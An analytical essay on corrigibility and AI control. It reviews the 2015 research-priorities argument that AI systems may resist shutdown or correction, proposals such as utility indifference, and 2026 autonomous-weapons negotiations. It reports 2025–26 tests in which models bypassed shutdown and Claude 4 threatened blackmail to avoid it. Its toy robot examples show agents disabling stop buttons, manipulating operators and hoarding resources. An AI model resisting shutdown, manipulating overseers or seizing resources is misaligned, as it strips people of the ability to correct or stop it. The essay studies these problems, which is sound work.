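Between the two versions of the priorities document, AI researchers released a separate open letter about autonomous weapons on 28 July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Russell and Tegmark both signed it, and about 20,000 other people eventually did too, including nearly 3,000 AI and robotics researchers. The letter warned of an arms race that would make autonomous weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and of sales to terrorists and dictators. The published version of the priorities document adds a question about whether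 such weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists", which seems to echo the letter.

The priorities document only raised the question of a ban, but the letter's signatories called for one on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The scope of that ban depends on the meaning of "meaningful human control", which the letter did not define. Article 36, the group that coined the phrase, repeated an earlier request in *Need for meaningful human control over weapons highlighted by AI experts*. It asked governments to explain how they understand and ensure control over the weapons they already have.

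### Human control in the rules of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report with possible elements of an agreement. The report includes a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which answers one of the questions from 2015. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the report defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

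Sari calls the definition a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The adopted text covers components "operating together", which could include a loose network where one sensor spots a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and whichever launcher is nearest fires. The combination may change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to say beforehand what the weapon system consists of. It would then be hard to say what an operator is supposed to control.

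The negotiators' text no longer seems to include the word "meaningful". ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". At the experts' last session, a side event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The ICRC still uses the word, and did so on 18 November in the headline of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

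A different adjective would matter little if the draft's details were strong. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the draft's specific measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. It also urged them to keep the requirements for realistic testing and for weapons that are "adequately predictable and reliable", which it considered essential to making human control meaningful. It regretted that the draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and no longer restricted the weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects may be lawful targets only temporarily, so a bus that was carrying soldiers may no longer be one when the weapon finds it.

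States disagree about what the adopted requirement means. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to delegates the following week as a requirement of control and human judgment, with details of how people exercise them. Russia's delegate replied that the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate says that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a human on the loop might be enough, and perhaps good design would be enough even if nobody monitored the weapon.

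In civilian law, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires human oversight. The organisers of the side event on the move away from the word "meaningful" planned to compare that act with South Korea's framework law on AI to see how "human judgment and control" might work in practice.

The CCW's members took up the experts' report at a conference in Geneva in November. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. After negotiating through the night, the members reached a weaker agreement early on 21 November. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said they had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026)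 reported. They left open whether it would be binding.

The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", but said the glass was half full or half empty. "States have agreed it is sufficient to just talk about the issue," Tegmark said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), adding that this was the fourteenth year of talk. Drafting at least obliges governments to write a requirement for human control into treaty language. But they decide by consensus, so any one government can keep that language so vague that having a person at a fire button would satisfy it.

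## Long-term control: systems that resist shutdown and correction

The argument about shutdown takes up one paragraph, four sentences long, in the long-term part of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark reason as follows:

1. An AI system selects the actions that best allow it to complete its task.
2. It won't complete the task if people deactivate it, give it a different job or greatly change how it makes decisions.
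3. Avoiding such interventions is therefore a "natural subgoal" of the task.
4. People will sometimes want to intervene in these ways.
5. The system then has a reason to resist them.

The argument applies even to a system with no fear of death and no objective besides its task. The *AI Magazine* version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* repeats the paragraph word for word, except for new reference numbers.

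### A robot that disables its stop button

Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 for finishing its round and 0 otherwise. There is a 0.2 chance that its operator will press the stop button before it finishes. The robot can disable the button, but that takes time and lowers its score by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it disables the button, it is sure to finish and scores 10 − 1 = 9, so a robot that maximizes its expected score will disable the button.

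Whether the robot disables the button depends on the numbers. Disabling it removes a 0.2 chance of losing 10, which is worth 2, so the robot does it only if it would lose less than 2 by doing so. If the operator stopped only one round in twenty, disabling the button would be worth 0.5, and the robot would leave it alone. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that a system of this kind "would rationally avoid these changes". That is a little too strong, because a rational system avoids them only when it loses less by avoiding them than by accepting them.

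Disabling a shutdown button will often take a capable system little effort. A clumsy robot might need hours to reach the button's wiring, while a system that can edit its own software might need almost no time. A simple robot also won't think of the idea. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper from which the priorities document takes that term, says that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, but that problems arise with agents that can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the programmers.

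The same calculation applies to changes to the robot's objective. If the engineers changed it to collecting litter, the robot would deliver no parcels, and that future scores 0 under its present objective, the same as shutdown. Even if the robot could work out that its engineers had meant it to collect litter all along, it would still choose according to its present objective, under which the correction is a loss.

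### Omohundro, Bostrom, and Wissner-Gross and Freer

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite a talk and a paper for the "natural subgoal". Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving AI, gave the talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), at a conference in San Francisco. He argued that almost any rational agent will have four "drives", including self-preservation. An agent's goals go unmet in most futures where somebody switches it off, so it gives those futures the lowest possible utility. Omohundro imagined a programmer who writes a chess program and discovers that "the damn thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off". He expected such agents to protect their utility functions too, for example by locking copies away in safe places.

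He concluded that an agent of this kind will do "almost anything it can" to survive. This doesn't follow, because the delivery robot also gives shutdown its lowest score but will not spend more than 2 to prevent it. Omohundro was more careful about exceptions. He said agents follow the drives "unless there is an explicit payoff for them not to", and the main remedy in the priorities document is such a payoff.

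Bostrom (2012) made the claim more general and more exact, arguing that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The philosopher David Thorstad quotes this wording in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), then criticises what people have built on the thesis. Bostrom's version supports a prediction about agents whose goals nobody knows in detail, which is useful when designers can't be sure what objective a system has ended up with. But it can't settle what one particular system will do, because "a wide range" doesn't cover every goal or every situation.

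*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* also cites a physics paper for its aside that "seeking unconstrained situations is sometimes a useful heuristic". In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) simulated simple mechanical systems under an artificial force, F = T∇S, where S measures the variety of paths open to the system up to some future time and T sets the strength of the force. The force pushes the system towards states that keep more futures open. In the simulations, a particle drifted to the middle of its box, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, and a disc knocked a smaller disc into a narrow tube, which freed a third disc stuck inside.

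None of these systems had a task or an off switch. A switched-off robot has few possible futures, so a rule of keeping options open would steer it away from shutdown, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not discuss this. Their simulations show that keeping options open can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. They are not evidence that a system with a task will keep its options open, a claim the shutdown argument depends on.

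### What the short definition of "corrigible" leaves out

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark describe systems that avoid being deactivated, repurposed or altered, and write that systems which "do not exhibit these behaviors" have been called corrigible. Soares and colleagues require much more of a corrigible system.

| Requirement in *Corrigibility* | In the priorities document's definition? |
|---|---|
| The system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off | Tolerance only |
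| It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | Only where the aim is to avoid shutdown or alteration |
| It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage | No |
| It preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems | No |

If the wire to the delivery robot's stop button works loose, nobody can stop the robot. It still counts as corrigible by the short definition, because it didn't loosen the wire and does nothing to avoid shutdown. A robot also counts as corrigible if it builds three helpers to speed up its round and leaves out their stop buttons because buttons take time to fit. It would accept shutdown itself, but the helpers would carry on.

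The manipulation requirement matters even when the robot has no incentive to stay on. Soares and colleagues also give a separate list of conditions for a good shutdown button, which includes that an agent must have no incentive to get the button pressed. A robot that ran into a fence so that its operator would stop it would violate this condition but still meet the short definition.

The priorities document is a list of topics, and it cites *Corrigibility*. Just before the key paragraph, it also calls for research on systems that "allow for reliable human control", which would cover a loose wire. But its definition alone describes a much easier problem than the one in *Corrigibility*. Its tone is also milder. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark say that avoidance of shutdown "could become problematic", whereas Soares and colleagues consider a failure to produce corrigible agents a sufficient reason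 to give up on a project.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggest that researchers might find a utility function, or a way of making decisions, that gives a system no reason to avoid shutdown. The best-developed such idea in 2015 was utility indifference. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) introduced it with the example of a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so the threat alone does not make it behave. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion instead.

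For the delivery robot, this means awarding 10 for shutdown as well as for finishing. Leaving the button alone now scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, while disabling it still scores 9, so the robot leaves it alone.

If the award is too low, the robot still disables the button, and if it is too high, the robot does better by getting itself shut down. Soares and colleagues prove a theorem for each case, and they warn that an agent with too high an award might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press the button. The table gives the limits on the robot's award, assuming that it can make shutdown either impossible or certain and loses the same amount either way.

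| Cost of interfering | Robot disables the button if the award is below | Robot gets itself shut down if the award is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 10.125 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

A rough guess at the award is good enough when interference is hard. As interference gets easier, the range of safe awards narrows to a single number. This is a problem because people most need the award for systems that can interfere easily. The right number also changes as the system works. If the round suddenly becomes worth 50, an award of 10 no longer balances it.

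Soares and colleagues therefore examine a version in which the award adjusts itself. Their agent takes an action, people either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. Its utility is

- U_N if nobody presses the button, where U_N is the programmers' first attempt at describing what they want;
- U_S + f if somebody presses it, where U_S rewards shutting down properly and f is a correction.

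The correction is f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed], where E is the expected value given the agent's first action. With this correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. If someone presses it, the agent shuts down, because f doesn't depend on its final action and only U_S affects its choice. The agent also won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

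Unfortunately, the robot won't give up any of its score to keep the button working either. Under the simple award, if the robot's wire is loose, nobody can stop it and it scores 10 for finishing. Repairing the wire would take 0.1 off its score, leaving 9.9 whatever the operator does, so it leaves the wire loose.

An obvious answer is to penalize the robot for having a broken button, for example by setting U_S to −100 if somebody presses the button and the robot keeps going.

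| | Repairs the wire | Leaves it loose |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −100 |
| Correction f | 9.9 | 110 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9.9 | 10 |

The correction exactly cancels the punishment. A punishment of a million would make no difference, since f would grow by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent won't give up even a little utility to preserve the shutdown mechanism, however large the harm from losing it.

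The agent also behaves as though nobody will ever press the button. In the paper's example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it only watches the toss. But it can also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make tails any less likely. A delivery robot with this flaw might arrange to be stopped every morning that traffic is heavy.

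Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixed if the agent replaced this conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning about what would happen if nobody pressed the button. They considered the agent's neglect of the button harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique. They reported that a newer version by Armstrong avoided the neglect, but that its agents still acted as if they had false beliefs and would accept bad gambles.

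They were also sceptical of adding penalties for deception, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways to do it that the penalty's definition missed. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element instead of changing the heating.

### Hibbard's agents that learn human values

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also call for theoretical frameworks covering "the space of potential systems that avoid undesirable behaviors" and cite three works by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard worked on what an agent's objective should be, hoping that a good enough objective would give the agent no reason to behave in the ways Omohundro and Bostrom described.

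In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard objected to the word "drives", arguing that the mathematics of rational agents includes only a utility function, a model of the environment and the actions that score best. He preferred "unintended instrumental actions", and concluded that one can tell whether an agent will do something harmful by asking whether doing it would raise the agent's utility. Bostrom had imagined a system that computes digits of pi and destroys humanity to remove threats and gain computing power. Hibbard replied that an agent whose utility rises with people's health and well-being has no motive for such an act.

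Getting human values into the utility function is difficult. People can't write their own values down accurately, and learning them takes a powerful AI, which isn't safe until it has learned them. Hibbard tried to avoid this problem by using two agents, one after the other. The first only watches people and builds a model of the world that includes each person's values. Many human-level AI systems, assumed to be safe, interact with people on its behalf. He proved that the first agent will report its best model and do nothing else. All its data come from before the report, so the report can't improve its score, and the agent doesn't predict what people will do with the model.

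The second agent has the simulated people in the model rate possible futures from 0 to 1, then chooses actions using an average that gives extra weight to the least satisfied. An obvious way for it to raise the ratings is to change people until they are easy to please. Hibbard blocked this by having the simulated people judge the future by the values they held when the model was made.

Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) added more parts, including a self-modelling framework that lets an agent with limited resources evaluate having more resources, a filter against actions that corrupt the source of the agent's rewards, and verification logic that reduces an agent's motive to modify its own program. The first two subjects also appear in the title of his 2015 workshop paper, "Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption", the third work that the priorities document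 cites.

If the second agent has learned people's values correctly, it should accept shutdown whenever people would be better off without it. If it has learned them badly, the original problem comes back, because it has a reason to resist anyone who would stop it from acting on the wrong values. Revising its model as it gathers data helps with some errors, but not much if the error is in the method for turning data into values. Utility indifference, by contrast, is meant to work even when U_N is wrong. The proposal also needs a supply of safe, human-level AI systems before it can start.

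Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, looked back on his 2012 paper, which had won a safety prize from the organization that became MIRI but had since been "largely forgotten". He saw vindication in a new book by Russell with similar principles. He also considered it a weakness that his paper hadn't mentioned research on inverse reinforcement learning.

### "Tractable and useful"

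*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* says that "both theoretical and practical work" on corrigible systems "appears tractable and useful". The papers it cites are less encouraging. Soares and colleagues list five conditions for a utility function with a shutdown button: the agent shuts down on command, doesn't prevent the command, doesn't cause it, passes the same obedience on to any agent it builds, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. They write that they know of no solution that meets all five, and they think it possible that no simple combination of the normal and shutdown utility functions can. They suggest that researchers may have to abandon utility maximization, but they don't know what would replace it.

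Two of the conditions conflict. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as before until someone presses the button won't put any effort into maintaining the button, while an agent that puts maintenance above everything else might spend all its time checking and rechecking it. Somebody has to decide how much maintenance is enough.

U_S is also hard to specify. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown command arrives while it is constructing a building. Halting all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built could require parts of the agent to stay on for days.

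Hibbard has described the agent in his 2012 paper as computable in principle but not in practice, and in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he rated the prospects of proving its ethical properties as "very low". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite elsewhere, lists the largest number of tractable questions in another area, the search for an agent design that reliably pursues a given set of objectives.

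"Tractable" is defensible if it means that people could make progress on the question, not that a solution was near. In about ten pages, Soares and colleagues turned a vague worry into a three-step model, proved six theorems about it and found exactly why a promising idea fails. They called the field "ripe for study". The claim about practical work had even less support, since neither *Corrigibility* nor Hibbard's 2012 paper contains an experiment.

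Experiments came later. Thorstad describes one, published in 2026, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a small grid. An agent could delay its shutdown and make the game longer by going to a button. The researchers rewarded agents both for collecting coins efficiently in a game of any given length and for showing no preference between lengths. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

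An agent with no preference between short and long games gives up useful work. If it can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one, it picks each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, when it could have had 100. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is justified unless resistance to shutdown is a serious danger. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

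### Does a system have to maximize anything?

The argument in the priorities document assumes that a system selects the actions that best allow it to complete its task. Many AI systems don't work that way, but a system that doesn't maximize can still have an incentive to disable its shutdown button if its standard for acceptable plans is strict enough. Suppose a delivery robot accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 7. If leaving the button alone scores 8 and disabling it scores 9, both plans are acceptable, and the robot has no particular reason to disable the button. But if the owner wants more reliable deliveries and raises the minimum to 8.5, only the plan that disables the button is acceptable.

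Omohundro's more ambitious reply was that self-improving systems will become maximizers. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, using up fuel and gaining nothing. A system that can modify itself has a reason to remove such loops from its preferences. This argument is plausible for such systems, but it doesn't cover those that don't rewrite themselves. A system with consistent preferences could also still prefer to obey a stop command.

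The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from weaker assumptions than full utility maximization. As Thorstad sets out the proof, it assumes that the agent has transitive preferences, prefers higher chances of things it likes, and plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later. It also assumes that the agent doesn't mind whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, as long as the results are the same. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen without a press.

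Thorstad objects to the requirement about interfering. An agent that gives weight to people's wishes could treat tampering with its shutdown button after a request to shut down as bad in itself. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The comparison fits a well-trained dog, so the problem becomes how to train the agent, and Thornley argued that training agents to dislike button-tampering would be hard.

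### When the task or the evidence favours stopping

The subgoal also depends on the task. A robot whose only task is to switch itself off has no reason to resist shutdown. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building agents with shutdown as their final goal. If such an agent escaped human control, it would shut itself down, which would also warn people about what it could do. Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent with this goal might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it sounds, since an agent with access to its own off button would just press it. Their argument is weaker for an agent that can't reach the button.

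Whether a system obeys a stop command also depends on what it knows. The command is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a robot's objective gives −50 for a round in which it injures somebody and 10 for a round in which it doesn't, and the robot infers from a stop command that carrying on has a 30% chance of injuring somebody. Carrying on has an expected score of 0.3 × (−50) + 0.7 × 10 = −8, and stopping scores 0, so it stops. Thorstad argues that many agents would reason this way after an emphatic warning, and Russell later used a related idea as the basis for his work on off switches.

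But the robot stops because its objective already counts injuries. A robot whose objective counts only parcels could draw the same inference from the command and drive on. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, leave it uncertain about what satisfies them, and expect to correct it by complaining. The agent studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resists any attempt to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to satisfy them and not about the goal itself, which its programmers got wrong.

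Developers mostly train modern systems on examples instead of writing the objective themselves, so possibly nobody knows what the objective is. Victoria Krakovna studied this case in 2023 with János Kramár, who had contributed to the priorities document. In their argument, an agent meets a situation unlike anything in its training, in which it can shut down or go on. For any objective that favours shutting down, swapping the value of the off state with the value of another state the agent can keep returning to produces a new objective that fits the training equally well. The new objective favours going on, as long as the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of objectives that favour shutdown.

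The proof's weak point is its assumption that training makes all these objectives equally likely. Thorstad points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. Because trained systems generalize, the proof can't give the probability that a real model will resist shutdown. It does show that good behaviour in training isn't enough to establish how a model will respond to shutdown if the training never involved it.

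In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also tested the general thesis by choosing an agent's desires at random. Gallow found that rational choice still produces some biases, including one towards preserving the agent's desires. This modestly supports the part of the 2015 argument about altering a system, although a bias is weaker than the prediction that a system "would rationally avoid" alteration.

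Thorstad mainly objects to using these arguments to show that AI threatens human survival. To pose that threat, he says, an agent would have to resist shutdown even when continuing would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would badly set back most goals that people might give it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a risk of extinction directly from the example of a chess program. It is less effective against the paragraph by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who say only that people may have trouble deactivating or repurposing a system, a problem that an owner would want to solve even for a delivery robot.

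### Tests of AI models in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 researchers could directly test whether AI models resist shutdown. In an experiment that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model did not tamper with the shutdown mechanism, but *Corrigibility* separately rules out this kind of manipulation.

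Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models for resistance to shutdown, in what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study of the question. While working through a series of mathematics problems, the models learned that they would be shut down before they finished. The most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to accept shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials.

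The first result fits the 2015 argument well, because the models had a task that shutdown would interrupt and nobody had told them to put shutdown first. But the models may simply have been following the clearest instruction they had. Researchers at Google DeepMind found support for this second explanation. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after being told this, though one concerned only with getting the problems solved might not have, since its replacement could solve them.

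Thorstad concludes that the evidence for dangerous resistance is thin. Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which nobody could get hurt, and clear instructions removed nearly all the resistance in every model but one. They tested models from 2025, and they tested only shutdown, so their results don't show how a model would respond to developers changing its objective. Still, an operator who has just seen a delivery robot turn towards a child may not word a stop command carefully or give reasons for it, so a robot that stops only after a full explanation would be of little use to them.

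## Other long-term control topics: resources, limited goals and loss of control

The rest of the long-term control passage in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* deals with systems that gather resources or rearrange their surroundings to get a task done. Even one that always stops when told can do damage before anyone gives the command. A delivery robot, for example, might have spent the morning reserving every charging point in the neighbourhood. The passage ends with the possibility that people lose control of AI altogether.

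### Why resources help with most tasks

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark call resource acquisition "another natural subgoal", citing the same works by Omohundro and Bostrom as for the shutdown argument, and give information about the environment, safety from disruption and freedom of action as examples. For the delivery robot, these could be a map showing which streets have steps, a spare battery and the codes to locked courtyards. The robot scores nothing for having them, but each helps it deliver more parcels. They would be just as useful if its job were reading water meters, so someone who doesn't know the robot's task can still guess that it would try to get them.

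One could treat resistance to shutdown as a kind of resource acquisition, since safety from disruption includes safety from the stop button. Both come from choosing whatever best completes the task, but they need different remedies. Awarding the robot 10 for being shut down makes it indifferent to the button but has no effect on how many charging points it reserves while it is running. Resistance to shutdown is also mainly a problem for the robot's operator, while reserving charging points stops neighbours who never agreed to the robot's task from charging their cars.

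Later work supports only part of the claim about resources. Gallow's study of agents with randomly chosen desires found a bias towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave more options open, but no bias towards acquiring resources in general. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had allowed for such a result by asking under what conditions resource acquisition is the best strategy "(or likely to be selected by a given system)". The bracketed words matter because a system may never discover its best strategy, as when a robot that has only ever practised driving does not consider buying a battery.

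### Stabilization, from pantries to pavements

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark then broaden the topic with a term from planning research. Kristian Hammond, Timothy Converse and Joshua Grass introduced the term in *The stabilization of environments* (1995) for cases where an agent's actions change its environment, which "comes to be better fitted to the agent as time goes on".

Most research on planning had assumed that agents exploit regularities they find in the world. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) pointed out that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can also create and maintain regularities. Agre and Horswill give examples from homes and hospitals in *Lifeworld Analysis*. People keep the pantry stocked and put things back where they belong, so they know where to find the hammer or the open box of corn flakes. They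 do this without a particular use in mind. Similarly, hospital staff would go on washing their hands and disinfecting the bathrooms even if there were temporarily no patients.

These researchers saw stabilization as good because it lets an agent of limited ability cope with a complicated world. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark borrowed the idea to describe a danger. It suited them because it covers more than acquiring resources. For example, a robot that always leaves its charger by the door acquires nothing, but it still makes its surroundings more convenient for itself.

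Stabilizing an environment becomes dangerous when the agent shares it with others. Tidying a pantry causes no such problem when the people who tidy it are also the ones who cook. But suppose the delivery robot learns that parked bicycles slow it down, and starts reporting them to the council for removal. After a month the pavements are clear and deliveries are faster, but residents have nowhere to leave their bicycles, though no single report would have alarmed anyone. Stop commands also interrupt the robot's routine, so a street where nobody ever gives one would suit it even better. Stabilization is therefore the broadest of the three ideas, and includes both resistance to shutdown and resource acquisition.

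An agent won't necessarily take stabilization to extremes, because keeping things in order takes effort. Hammond's *Learning and Enforcement* (1990) describes trade-offs that an agent faces when it imposes order to make its own planning and learning easier. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark worry about "radical stabilization", but they do not say at what point stabilization becomes radical.

### Goals of limited scope

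One remedy they suggest investigating is "domestic" goals, which are "limited in scope in some way". The term comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Capping a robot's goal, the obvious way to limit it, doesn't limit what the robot will do to make sure it reaches the cap. Suppose a delivery robot scores 1 for delivering ten parcels by six o'clock and nothing extra for an eleventh. On its usual route it has a 95% chance of success. Carrying a spare battery raises this to 98%, and reserving all the charging points as well raises it to 99%. If these precautions don't lower its score, a robot that maximizes its expected score will take them all.

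*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* changed the wording to goals that demand plans "whose consequences are limited in scope". This is an improvement because a robot that delivers only ten parcels may still reserve every charging point, which is a consequence. But somebody has to decide which consequences count. Delivering a parcel of life-saving medicine has a large effect, and so does failing to deliver it. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints avoid this difficulty by protecting only the conditions a designer has listed. A domestic goal is supposed to protect things nobody thought to list, which makes it more useful and much harder to define.

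The survey puts this suggestion and the shutdown argument together under "Corrigibility and Domesticity". The pairing makes sense because limited goals reduce the harm a system does before anyone notices a problem, and corrigibility lets people deal with the harm that the limits don't prevent.

### Discounting the future

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also suggest studying how "large temporal discount rates" affect resource acquisition. An agent that discounts the future gives a reward less weight the later it arrives. If its discount factor is γ, a number between 0 and 1, a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value.

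Suppose the robot can spend 1 now on a battery that will earn it an extra 5 in ten steps. It buys the battery if 5γ¹⁰ is more than 1, so γ must be above (1/5)^(1/10), or about 0.85.

| Discount factor per step | Present value of 5 in ten steps | Does the robot spend 1 to get it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.52 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | No |

Acquiring resources usually means giving something up now for a later gain, so steep discounting makes them less attractive. It still allows investments with quick or very large returns. If the battery earned its 5 in two steps, the robot would acquire it at any discount factor above about 0.45. Even with a ten-step wait, a robot with a discount factor of 0.8 will give up 1 for anything that brings in more than about 9.3. A more capable system will probably find faster and larger returns, so a discount factor that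 restrains a less capable robot may not be low enough to restrain it.

Discounting also doesn't prevent a robot from resisting shutdown when it is close to finishing a task. In the earlier example, the robot lost 1 by disabling the stop button but avoided a 0.2 chance of losing 10, an expected benefit of 2. With a discount factor of 0.8, that benefit is worth 2 × 0.8³ = 1.02 when the robot is three steps from finishing, so it still disables the button. At four steps, the benefit is worth only 0.82, so the robot leaves the button alone.

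Steep discounting also makes an agent give little weight to later harm. Suppose the robot loses 50 for damaging a bridge, but only 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, that loss counts for only 0.58 today, so the robot will damage the bridge to gain 1 now. Designers would have to weigh this risk against the benefit of a robot that hoards less.

The survey goes further and proposes investigating steep discounting as a way of controlling the incentives of "an untrusted general AI". Krakovna and Kramár later argued that trained agents will avoid shutdown only if they give enough weight to the distant future, which gives the proposal some support. But developers would need a reliable way to set the discount factor, and developers who can't be sure what objective a system has learned also can't be sure how much it discounts the future.

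### Uncertainty and risk aversion

Another question in the survey is whether "high Bayesian uncertainty and agent respect for the unknown" could work as a safety mechanism. An agent with Bayesian uncertainty expresses its uncertainty as probabilities and updates them as evidence comes in. The survey cites a paper by Dewey and a 2011 talk by Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon on risk-averse preferences.

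Uncertainty makes an agent cautious only if the agent also dislikes risk or has a rule against acting when it knows too little. Suppose neither is true of the robot, which thinks a shortcut across a garden has a 90% chance of a gain of 2 and a 10% chance of a loss of 5. The expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3, so it takes the shortcut.

Whether risk aversion makes the robot safer depends on which option is the gamble. The robot would be risk-averse if, for example, it valued outcomes by their square roots.

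- **Defiance is the gamble.** The robot can cooperate and get 6 for certain, or steal a van for a 70% chance of 10 and otherwise get nothing. A risk-neutral robot steals the van, because 7 is more than 6. The risk-averse robot cooperates, because √6 is 2.45 and 0.7 × √10 is only 2.21.
- **Obedience is the gamble.** Leaving the stop button alone gives the robot an 80% chance of 10, as before, and a risk-neutral robot would give up to 2 to disable the button. The risk-averse robot values the gamble at 0.8 × √10 = 2.53, the same as a certain 6.4, so it would give up to 3.6.

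Risk aversion therefore makes an agent less inclined to rebel against people who treat it predictably, but more inclined to protect itself from people who might interrupt it.

### Systems that only answer questions

The survey also covers alternatives to building an agent. An "Oracle AI" would only answer questions about the world, and a "Virtual AI" would act only in an abstract world, with no way of knowing that it does. The common assumption that such systems are safe "has not been substantiated", according to the survey. The survey argues that an oracle that became superintelligent by improving itself would probably develop a goal of acquiring knowledge. The oracle might then slant its answers to get its users to run experiments it wanted to learn from.

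This is the same argument as the one about resources, with information as the resource. It is persuasive if the oracle is an agent whose goal is to give accurate answers, since better information leads to better answers. It is weaker for a program that computes an answer and stops, because something would first have to give that program a goal. The compilers point out that people use "Oracle AI" for both kinds of system, and they ask whether systems that don't optimize anything can turn into optimizers, and how quickly.

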